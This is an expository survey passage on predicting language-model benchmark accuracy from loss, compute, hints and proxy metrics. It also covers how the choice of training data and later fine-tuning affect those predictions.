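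$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

For MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the fitted values were $a = -0.74$, $k = 4.83$, $L_0 = 0.62$ and $b = 1$. At a very high loss, this curve gives an accuracy of 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Reducing the loss from 1.0 to 0.9 bits per byte adds 5 points to the predicted accuracy, and reducing it from 0.7 to 0.6 adds 9. The HellaSwag curve is steeper, and at its steepest point an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by 2.3 points.

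The small models formed a "ladder" of 16, with four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four different amounts of data. Bhagia and colleagues used them to forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The ladder took 1 per cent of the compute of the two large models. The forecasts came within about 2 points of the true accuracy on four of eight benchmarks, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. The largest errors, 10 and 11 points, were on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions. The same ladder also predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy to within 3 points on HellaSwag and two other benchmarks, although its errors were larger overall.

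HellaSwag was one of the hardest benchmarks to forecast for Gadre and colleagues and one of the easiest for Bhagia and colleagues. Bhagia and colleagues used a task loss, but that explains only part of the difference, because their HellaSwag forecast still came within 5 points when they used the loss on C4 instead. A more likely reason is that they fitted their curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, while Gadre and colleagues used six models.

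These forecasts depend on how the test presents its questions. Bhagia and colleagues had the model score the text of each possible answer and counted the one with the lowest loss as its choice. If the prompt instead lists the options and the model has to name a letter, small models do no better than chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in this format stayed at chance for about 70,000 training steps, rose abruptly and then climbed slowly. To forecast its final MMLU score, the team had to fit the curve to checkpoints from the first half of the same run. The forecast was accurate to 0.3 points, but a developer can't make one this way until half of the training is done.

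### Why accuracy moves less smoothly than loss

Some benchmarks count an answer as correct only if every token matches the reference. If a model produces each token correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Ten-token answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% |
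| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss falls by almost half between the first two rows, but the score hardly changes. A smaller fall between the second and third rows adds 32 points. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that the larger models had suddenly acquired an ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Gadre and colleagues point out that the calculation is a special case of their formula, with $\epsilon = k = 1$ and $\gamma$ equal to the length of the answer.

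Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. Their scores depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, which the loss on the correct option doesn't measure. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem through the calculation of a score. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets all 0.6, the model answers wrongly, even though the loss on the correct option is the same. Rival words cause the same problem in speech recognition.

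Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely scores on individual questions correlated with training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of questions. They then divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options, so that the score also depended on the wrong ones. Only about 40 per cent of questions passed the same threshold, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong reduced the share further. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because opposite shifts of probability between wrong options need not cancel. Each shift affects accuracy only if one of the wrong options is close to overtaking the correct one.

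Bhagia and colleagues tried including the wrong options in the loss, which made the conversion from loss to accuracy slightly more accurate on average. But the new loss varied over a very narrow range. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83 per cent, so tiny errors in the predicted loss became large errors in accuracy. The forecasts for MMLU, which had been within a point, now missed by 9 and 10 points. The loss on the correct answer alone is easier to extrapolate, even though it contains less information about accuracy.

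### Noise between checkpoints

Accuracy also varies between checkpoints of the same run. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested a 13-billion-parameter model throughout its training on Japanese, English and code. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Two checkpoints picked at random from this period would therefore differ by about 3 points on average. The score over all task categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Answers to individual questions kept switching between right and wrong until late in training, and larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

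Loss is far less noisy. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of text, and the standard deviation of its loss across the samples was between 0.0002 and 0.003, at most about 0.1% of the loss.

A developer can use this noise to judge in advance which forecasts to trust. The table shows Bhagia and colleagues' noise measurements and forecast errors. The noise is the standard deviation of accuracy over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

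| Benchmark | Questions | Noise (points) | Forecast error, 7B model (points) | Forecast error, 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 0.35 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.40 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.43 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
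| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.95 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The four benchmarks with the least noise had the most accurate forecasts, but noise does not fully explain the errors. The errors on the two ARC benchmarks were more than 15 times the noise and arose mainly because the first formula predicted too high a loss.

Researchers can estimate noise from the final checkpoints of a single training run instead of training the same model many times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares the variation across these checkpoints with the variation caused by changing the random starting values or the order of the data. Across benchmarks, variation between checkpoints accounted for 82 per cent of the differences in noise from starting values and 86 per cent in noise from data order. Averaging the parameters of several neighbouring checkpoints can also reduce noise with little computation. Nishida and colleagues found that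 it made scores steadier and slightly higher in most task categories.

### How many benchmarks scale predictably

Gadre and colleagues had published results for all 46 of their benchmarks, including the 29 that they left out of the average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to these results and plotted accuracy against loss for each benchmark. Only 18 of the 46, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line once the loss had been suitably transformed. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

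- **Inverse:** accuracy falls as the loss improves.
- **Non-monotonic:** accuracy changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** accuracy tends to improve, but individual models are scattered widely around the trend.
- **Trendless:** accuracy has no visible relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** accuracy stays flat and then rises steeply.

The figure of 39 per cent depends on what counts as predictable. A breakthrough resembles the sigmoid that Bhagia and colleagues fitted successfully, so a forecaster could in principle predict it if some of the small models had already reached the steep part. If all of them are on the flat part, the forecaster cannot tell from the data where the rise will begin. An inverse or non-monotonic pattern is a more serious problem, because extrapolating from the small models can get even the direction of change wrong. The proportion could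 also be quite different for larger models, since the models in this sample were small by current standards and some of the benchmarks were too hard for most of them.

Lourie and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark keeps its pattern when another laboratory trains and tests the models. They compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and others released in 2025, and measured the loss of both sets on C4. The two projects shared ten benchmarks, and three of these had clearly different trends:

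- On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was non-monotonic in the older results and followed a clean curve in the newer ones. The older test offered fewer answer options.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the older results had a visible trend and the newer ones had none. The DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.
- On MMLU, accuracy rose with falling loss in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed.

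The projects used different architectures, prompts and numbers of worked examples, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. The testing software used in the older project had wrong answer labels for a fourth benchmark, Social IQa, which Lourie and colleagues excluded from their analysis. Even within one project, measuring loss on different text can reverse a comparison between training collections.

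### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by leaving out the loss altogether. They predict accuracy $Q$ from training compute $C$, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled to $Q$, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, for instance, ten times the compute halves $-\ln Q$, which is the same as taking the square root of $Q$. A rescaled accuracy of 1 per cent then becomes 10 per cent, and further tenfold increases in compute raise it to 32, 56 and 75 per cent. So two constants are enough to produce an S-shaped curve.

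Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts missed by 2.0 points on average, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (mathematics problems). In a comparison on the same models, the direct law missed by an average of 1.5 points, while two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 points with a straight line in the second step and 4.7 with a sigmoid. They attribute the difference to the second step magnifying errors in the predicted loss.

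Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, that a single formula was less robust than two. However, they fitted their single formula's seven constants to the final checkpoints of 16 models, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to dozens of runs. On CommonsenseQA, the seven-constant fit degenerated, and predicted accuracy did not depend on model size. Krajewski and colleagues also extrapolated much less far than Bhagia and colleagues, whose two OLMo 2 target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in their ladder.

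The experimental conditions also explain much of the contrast with the recount of 46 benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks, kept the data mixture fixed and used 20 training tokens per parameter in the main experiment. They discarded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat part of a breakthrough curve before fitting. They report that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks. When they trained on C4 alone, without the code and mathematics in their usual mixture, the models stayed at chance on coding and mathematics tests, so the law could not be fitted to those scores.

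Within those limits, the approach extends to other forecasts. A version with separate terms for parameters and data predicted accuracy for runs with different numbers of tokens per parameter, with an average error of 1.8 points. Another version predicted pass@N on coding problems from compute and the number of samples, with an average error of 2.8 points.

### Hinted scaling laws

Neither approach helps when all the affordable models score close to zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address this by making the benchmark easier in small, controlled steps. Their method works as follows:

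1. Take a benchmark with a worked solution to every problem, and define a hint level $H$, where 0 means the ordinary test.
2. Test the small models at many hint levels. With truncation, the prompt contains the first part of the solution, and $H$ is the fraction included. With masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with a random selection of words hidden, and $H$ is the fraction left visible.
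3. Fit one formula to the accuracy of all the small models at all hint levels.
4. Enter the size of the large model, set $H$ to 0 and calculate its accuracy on the ordinary test.

The formula is a sigmoid with a floor:

$$\text{Acc}(C, H) = \max\left(F,\; \ell + (u - \ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters, $F$ is the score of models that are too weak to make progress, and $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. The important assumption is that hints and scale are interchangeable at a constant rate. For example, if $\beta_2$ is three times $\beta_1$, raising $H$ from 0 to 1 helps as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. If the assumption holds, testing small models with hints shows the shape of the curve that large models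 will follow without them.

The best test of the method used Delphi, a series of models that differ in scale but share a recipe. On GSM8K, the Delphi models scored close to zero until training compute reached $10^{22}$ operations. When the prompt contained half the words of the solution, almost all scored above 7 per cent. For the longest forecasts, van Adrichem and colleagues used another kind of hint, called logit mixing. They put the solution in a stronger model's prompt, multiplied that model's raw scores for each possible next token by $H$, and added them to the small model's scores. A law fitted to Delphi models with at most $10^{20}$ operations predicted the accuracy of one with $10^{23}$, which was 25.9 per cent, to within 3 points. A standard law fitted to the ordinary scores of the same small models missed by 13 points, and including models with up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced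 the error only to 12.

The median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without, across Delphi and several released model families tested on GSM8K, the mathematics competition AIME and the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this gap arises because the main comparison includes only combinations of family and benchmark in which some models scored zero and others did not, and a standard fit has the least information in those cases. In one case, the standard fit used two Qwen2.5 models with scores near zero and predicted almost 100 per cent for the largest model in the family, which scored 12 per cent. The forecast with hints missed by 3 points. The comparison is good evidence that hints help when small models fail, but it does not show that they improve forecasts for benchmarks on which small models do well.

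The method needs verified solutions with readable reasoning, and logit mixing also needs a strong teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the small models. On Delphi, masking alone underestimated accuracy in long-range forecasts and truncation alone overestimated it, so their average worked partly because the errors cancelled. The forecasts are also sensitive to noise. The average error of the logit-mixing forecasts was 3.3 points with several training runs at most compute levels, and 10.2 points with a single run at each level. Delphi is the only one of the five model families built as a series with a single recipe, so some of the errors for the others may come from differences in how their developers trained them.

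Hints can also reduce the number of answers needed to rank weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06 and 0.81 per cent on AIME and established their true order with 4,096 answers per problem. One hinted answer per problem recovered this order about as well as five ordinary answers did. On Humanity's Last Exam, one hinted answer was as useful as about six ordinary ones, but the models' rankings by average accuracy and by pass@50 were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.05.

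## Comparing models trained on different data

Developers have to choose training data as well as a model's size and design. To compare two datasets, they have to train a model on each and measure both models' losses on the same validation text, which neither model saw in training. The training losses are not comparable because each is an average over a different text, and some texts are easier to predict than others. A model trained on simple children's stories could have a lower training loss than one trained on scientific papers and still have learned far less. The choice of validation text can determine which training data look better.

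### How the validation text changes the verdict

Lourie and colleagues used the results of Gadre and colleagues to compare two training collections. C4 consists of web pages, while RedPajama combines web pages with other material, including program code. They plotted benchmark scores against validation loss, measured first on C4 and then on code in 100 programming languages. A collection looks better on such a plot if its models score higher at the same loss.

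| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on program code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 looks better |
| CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The two columns use the same models and scores but different losses. The likely reason is that C4 excludes every page containing a curly bracket, which removed most program code. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both answer half the questions correctly and have a loss of 3.0 on web text. On code, the RedPajama model might have a loss of 1.5 and the C4 model 2.5. In a plot of score against loss on code, the C4 model reaches the same score with a much worse loss, so C4 looks like the better collection. A developer who picked the model with the lower loss on code would choose the RedPajama model, although the two models are equally good at the task.

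### Equal loss on the same training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which parts of a training recipe change the relation between loss on general text and task loss, the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Within one recipe, the two losses approximately followed a shifted power law:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

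$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection can reach on the general text and on the task, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the original curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints from their own runs and released models.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from a collection called The Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser had only a minor effect when loss was measured in bits per byte. Switching between two very different architectures, Llama (a transformer, the standard design for language models) and Mamba (a state-space model), also had little effect. Model size, the length of text that the model processes at once, and the optimiser settings tested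 had almost no effect.

The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. The first loss is averaged over five general texts and the second over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
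| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same loss on general text, but their task losses differed by 0.74. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text but a higher task loss than the FineWeb-Edu models. Switching architecture changed the task loss by at most 0.16.

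MMLU's exam questions account for more than four fifths of the gap between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, so it probably contains more text that resembles exam material. The C4 model had lower task loss on HellaSwag and PIQA. A single loss on general text cannot reflect such differences, because which dataset is better depends on the task.

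The evidence for equal capability at equal loss has two limits. First, accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as on task loss. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, even though their task loss followed the curve. Second, the result covers only conventional training methods. Liu and colleagues found, as did Min, that other changes to training could alter performance without a matching change in loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a method that adds layers gradually during training and changes how perplexity translates into accuracy. They also found that one group of released models deviated from their curves, perhaps because these models use the same parameters to represent input tokens and predict output tokens, but they did not test this explanation.

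### Choosing a model design by loss alone

If models trained on the same data have equal capabilities at equal loss, a developer can compare two designs without forecasting any benchmark score. The better design reaches a given loss with less compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds a method for low-compute experiments on this principle. When data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

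They recommend using many of these low-compute runs to tune hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training, because small models are very sensitive to them. With 4 random configurations at each model size, the best losses showed no scaling law, whereas 256 configurations gave an accurate one. Without such a search, one design may appear better than another only because its settings happened to be better chosen.

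As a test case, Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. At the sizes they tested, placing these layers before each block worked better than placing them after it, in line with current practice. The forecast for much larger models was less certain because it depended on whether the two designs had the same minimum possible loss. If they did, placing the layers before each block should remain better, but if each design had its own minimum, placing them after should eventually work better.

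Lourie and colleagues mostly assume the link between loss and capability, and write that their analysis will "rely on and assume" it. They checked it on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Models with the same loss had similar accuracy, even when their architectures were chosen at random, although the curves were sometimes noisy and did not always rise. The models had at most 268 million parameters, so these checks could not detect a failure that appears only in larger models. Lourie and colleagues also accept that their method does not work for choosing training data, because changing the data breaks the link.

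### Compression and benchmark scores

In an earlier study, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 released models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks. The models differed in size, tokeniser, architecture and training data, but their average scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against their average loss. The Pearson correlation was −0.93, meaning that models with lower loss tended to score higher.

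The study describes loss in terms of compression. A coding program that uses a model's probabilities can store a token of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress a text into a smaller file. Huang and colleagues measured this in bits per character and used a different text for each skill:

| Skill | Text used to measure loss | Examples of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
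| Knowledge and common sense | Recent web pages | TriviaQA, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | Recent code from GitHub, mainly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | Recent mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math |

Within each skill, the correlation was about −0.95. It was much weaker when mathematics benchmarks were paired with web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with code. A closer match could also strengthen the correlation, as with MMLU, where it was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. Matching the text to the skill therefore seems to remove part of the problem that Lourie and colleagues found with C4 and RedPajama, but the evaluator must know in advance which skill matters.

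The high correlation also reflects the wide range of models, which had between 1.3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Ranking a very weak model below a very strong one is easier than ranking two similar models. The root-mean-square deviation of scores from the straight line was 3.1 points. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, then when two models' predicted scores differ by 3 points, the model with the higher predicted score will have the lower actual score about a quarter of the time. Developers choosing between training collections often face differences of this size.

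Huang and colleagues tested only base models, because fine-tuning makes a model less suitable for predicting arbitrary text. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation. These models gave unusually high probabilities to questions from GSM8K and MATH, a sign that the questions had been in their training data, and they scored higher than their loss predicted. Loss has a practical advantage over benchmarks here, because an evaluator can easily replace the validation text with newly published documents. This doesn't take much text for knowledge benchmarks, since their correlation with loss stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

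### Ranking training collections with small models

*DataDecide* (2025) directly tested whether small experiments can identify the better training data. It trained models on 25 data collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and released more than 30,000 checkpoints. It controlled for differences in optimiser and model design, which other comparisons of released models confuse with the effect of the data. It then evaluated the models on ten benchmarks and measured how well the small models predicted which collections would be best for the largest ones.

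Their measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that the small models put in the same order as the large models do. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. A decision accuracy of 0.85 means that 255 pairs are in the right order, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.70 if there are no ties. Every pair counts equally, so misordering two almost equally good collections lowers decision accuracy as much as ranking a much worse collection above a better one.

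Reliably predicting which training data would give better results took much less compute for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, while Social IQa was difficult to predict at every model size. The target ranking comes from models with a billion parameters, so high decision accuracy does not guarantee that the same data would be best for a much larger model.

### Proxies from expert solutions

Benchmark accuracy tells us little about the smallest models, which often do no better than chance. Measures based on the probability a model assigns to an answer work better. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that such measures gave a decision accuracy above 80 per cent on several DataDecide benchmarks with 0.01 per cent of the large models' compute. They extend this approach to whole worked solutions. A model that cannot solve a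 problem may still assign a high probability to the right steps when given the beginning of a good solution.

The method needs a set of problems and a solution to each by an expert, who can be a person or a strong model. The candidate model processes the problem and the solution in a single forward pass, without writing anything itself. Patel and colleagues calculate ten statistics from its next-token probabilities at each position:

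- **Agreement with the expert:** whether the expert's token is among the model's 1, 2, 3 or 5 most likely tokens (four statistics), its rank, and the reciprocal of its rank.
- **Probability and uncertainty:** the loss on the expert's token, and the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.
- **Size of errors:** the gap in probability between the model's favourite token and the expert's, and the probability of the favourite when it is wrong.

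Many tokens in a solution are easy for every model, so a simple average can hide the important steps. Patel and colleagues therefore combine each statistic with eight weighting schemes. One weights all tokens equally, while others emphasise rare tokens, common tokens, or positions where the model is uncertain or disagrees with the expert. The score for one solution is a weighted average,

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

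where $m_t$ is the statistic at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. They reverse the sign of statistics such as loss so that a higher score should indicate a better model, and then average over all problems. Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 candidate proxies.

Suppose a solution has three tokens, and the model's most probable token matches the expert's at the first two positions but not at the third. With equal weights, the agreement is 67 per cent. If the model's entropy is 0.1 at each of the first two positions and 0.8 at the third, weighting by entropy reduces the agreement to 20 per cent, because the third position, where the model is most uncertain, carries 80 per cent of the weight.

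Patel and colleagues tested the proxies on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), programming (USACO), graduate-level science (GPQA) and broader professional and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). The expert solutions came from three strong open-weight models, and some had wrong answers. Calculating the proxies took less than five minutes per evaluation, while generating answers to 100 benchmark problems took about two hours.

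They chose the proxies using four benchmarks and a random 60 per cent of the models, and then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this for all 15 ways of setting aside two benchmarks, with 20 random samples of models. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings, and the range across the six benchmarks.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation | Range across benchmarks |
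|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 | 0.25–0.54 |
| rBridge (loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's probabilities) | 0.33 | 0.13–0.55 |
| One proxy | 0.54 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Combination of three proxies | 0.78 | 0.68–0.86 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.88 |

The low correlation for general loss is compatible with the results of Huang and colleagues, who used base models and matched the text to the skill. Here the models had gone through different kinds of further training, and the text was general. But relevant text alone was not enough. On MMLU-Pro, ordinary loss on the expert solutions ranked the models less accurately (correlation −0.27) than loss on web text did (−0.52). Most of the improvement came from choosing and combining other statistics.

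### What the proxies need

That choice requires benchmark scores. The linear combination's weights are fitted to pairs of models whose order on other benchmarks is already known, whereas the loss on web text needs no scores. The comparison between 0.81 and 0.36 therefore includes the benefit of this extra information. Each model's average score on the four known benchmarks would be a useful additional baseline, since a model good at one reasoning test is often good at another. The proxies are most valuable for a new model with no scores yet, but Patel and colleagues evaluated each ranking on all 18 models, including those they had used to choose the proxies.

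The correlation was still 0.74 with three benchmarks set aside and half of the models available. It fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the number of models, when scores were available on only one benchmark. One benchmark is not enough to tell a proxy that works generally from one that happens to suit that test. No single proxy worked well everywhere. Even when Patel and colleagues used all the true scores to pick the best one, its average correlation was only 0.62, while the best three together reached 0.88.

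The choice of experts may also affect the correlation. Half of the 18 models derive from the Qwen3 family, and one of the three experts belongs to the related Qwen3-Next series, so a candidate might agree with an expert partly because they share a writing style. Averaging over three experts should reduce this effect, but the correlation alone cannot rule it out.

Patel and colleagues also used their proxies to rank the 25 DataDecide collections. They calculated the proxies on small models (4 to 90 million parameters), using solutions to the ten multiple-choice benchmarks from an expert model, Llama 3.3 70B. The best proxy measured how often the expert's token was among the small model's five most likely tokens, giving more weight to common tokens. It reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model. Ranking the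 collections by the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same decision accuracy.

This saving is probably overestimated, because Patel and colleagues identified the best of the 80 proxies by comparing their rankings with the true ranking. A developer with new collections would have to choose a proxy without knowing the true ranking. The best proxy for ranking collections emphasised common tokens, while the one they selected most often for ranking reasoning models emphasised rare tokens, so a proxy's success in one setting is a poor guide to which proxy to choose in another. They also have no comparable test for reasoning benchmarks, because DataDecide covers only simpler multiple-choice questions.

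The proxies can also help predict how accurate a model will be later in the same training run. For each of ten benchmarks, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from the first 80,000 training steps and used them to estimate accuracy at step 1.4 million. They chose the proxy using only the early checkpoints, not the final accuracy. The average error was 2.4 points with the proxies, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute. The proxies gave the most accurate estimate on five of the ten benchmarks. Loss was better on ARC-Easy, with an error of 0.1 points compared with 4.9 for the proxy.

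## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to the prediction

Most people use a foundation model only after somebody has adapted it. Adaptation improves some models more than others, which can change their ranking. For example, a base model that scores 50 per cent and gains 10 points from fine-tuning ends up behind one that scores 45 per cent and gains 20. A developer who picks a base model by its loss or benchmark score therefore assumes that such differences in gain are small, or that better models gain more. Two recent studies of this assumption seem to contradict each other.

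### Fifty variants of one model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, each on 100 billion tokens. They varied the learning rate, the mixture of sources and the training objective. Some variants learned to predict the next token, some to fill in short gaps in a text (span corruption), and others to do a combination of tasks.

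Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned every variant on common-sense reasoning, on answering questions using a retrieved document, and on answering questions from memory. The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs. For each measure taken before fine-tuning, they counted how often it correctly predicted which model in a pair would do better afterwards, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with a document | Questions from memory |
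|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing spans | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on common sense, one example in the prompt | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Score on questions with a document, five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Score on questions from memory, five examples | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier combining all five measures | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary perplexity was worse than chance at predicting results on all three tasks. The score on questions with a document was the best single predictor, even for the other question-answering task. The score on questions from memory was slightly worse than chance at predicting results on its own task.

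The classifier in the last row is a set of decision trees that takes both models' values on all five measures, plus the differences and products of those values. Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs from a random 60 per cent of the models, tested it on pairs from the rest, and repeated this 20 times. Perplexity gave the wrong answer for 63 to 69 per cent of the test pairs, and the classifier for 25 to 27 per cent. A classifier trained on one task and tested on another was still right 71 to 73 per cent of the time.

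However, perplexity is an easy baseline to beat here. Always choosing the model with the *higher* perplexity would have been right for 63 to 69 per cent of the test pairs, only 6 to 9 percentage points below the classifier. A developer could not have known in advance to reverse the rule, but the comparison shows that much of the classifier's improvement over perplexity comes from correcting the direction of the prediction. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that the classifier exploits the negative relation between low perplexity and good results.

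The classifier is also unreliable when two models perform similarly. Its accuracy was near 50 per cent for the fifth of model pairs with the most similar results and about 90 per cent for the fifth with the largest differences. When it ranked sets of candidates, the best model was always among its top seven or eight, so a developer would have to fine-tune that many to be sure of finding it.

### Why perplexity pointed the wrong way

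The scores that Zeng and colleagues published for each model suggest several reasons, including the learning rate. They trained models on the same data with seven objectives, using five learning rates for each. For every objective, the model with the highest learning rate had a higher perplexity than the one with the lowest, but did better on all three tasks after fine-tuning. Leaving out ties, the model with the lower perplexity did better on common sense in only 11 of the 67 pairs that differed only in learning rate.

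The training objective had a similar effect. Among the seven models with the highest learning rate, the one trained purely on next-token prediction had the lowest perplexity and the lowest common-sense score (70.9), while the one trained purely on span corruption had the highest perplexity and the highest score (75.4). The comparison is partly unfair, because perplexity measures next-token prediction, which the second model did not practise during the additional training. But this mismatch does not fully explain the result, since among the five next-token models that differed only in learning rate, the model with lower perplexity scored better in 3 of 9 untied comparisons on common sense and 1 of 10 on questions with a document.

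The choice of validation text also mattered, as it did in the comparison of C4 with RedPajama. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on The Pile, which mixes many kinds of text. They compared two next-token models trained at the same learning rate, one only on web pages from Common Crawl and the other on a broad mixture. The Common Crawl model had a higher perplexity on The Pile but scored slightly higher on common sense (71.6 against 71.0).

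In the published scores, one model gets 0.15 on questions answered from memory, while all the others get between 34.9 and 39.1, and two pairs of models with different descriptions have identical results. These oddities are too small to change the conclusion, because the model that scored 0.15 appears in only 4 per cent of the pairs compared, and perplexity also did worse than chance on the other two tasks.

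### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that perplexity predicted results after fine-tuning fairly well. They began by studying why benchmarks often rank the same models differently. They attribute this to some models having seen more material resembling a particular test during training. A model may therefore do well on a benchmark because of this preparation rather than because it is a better basis for adaptation.

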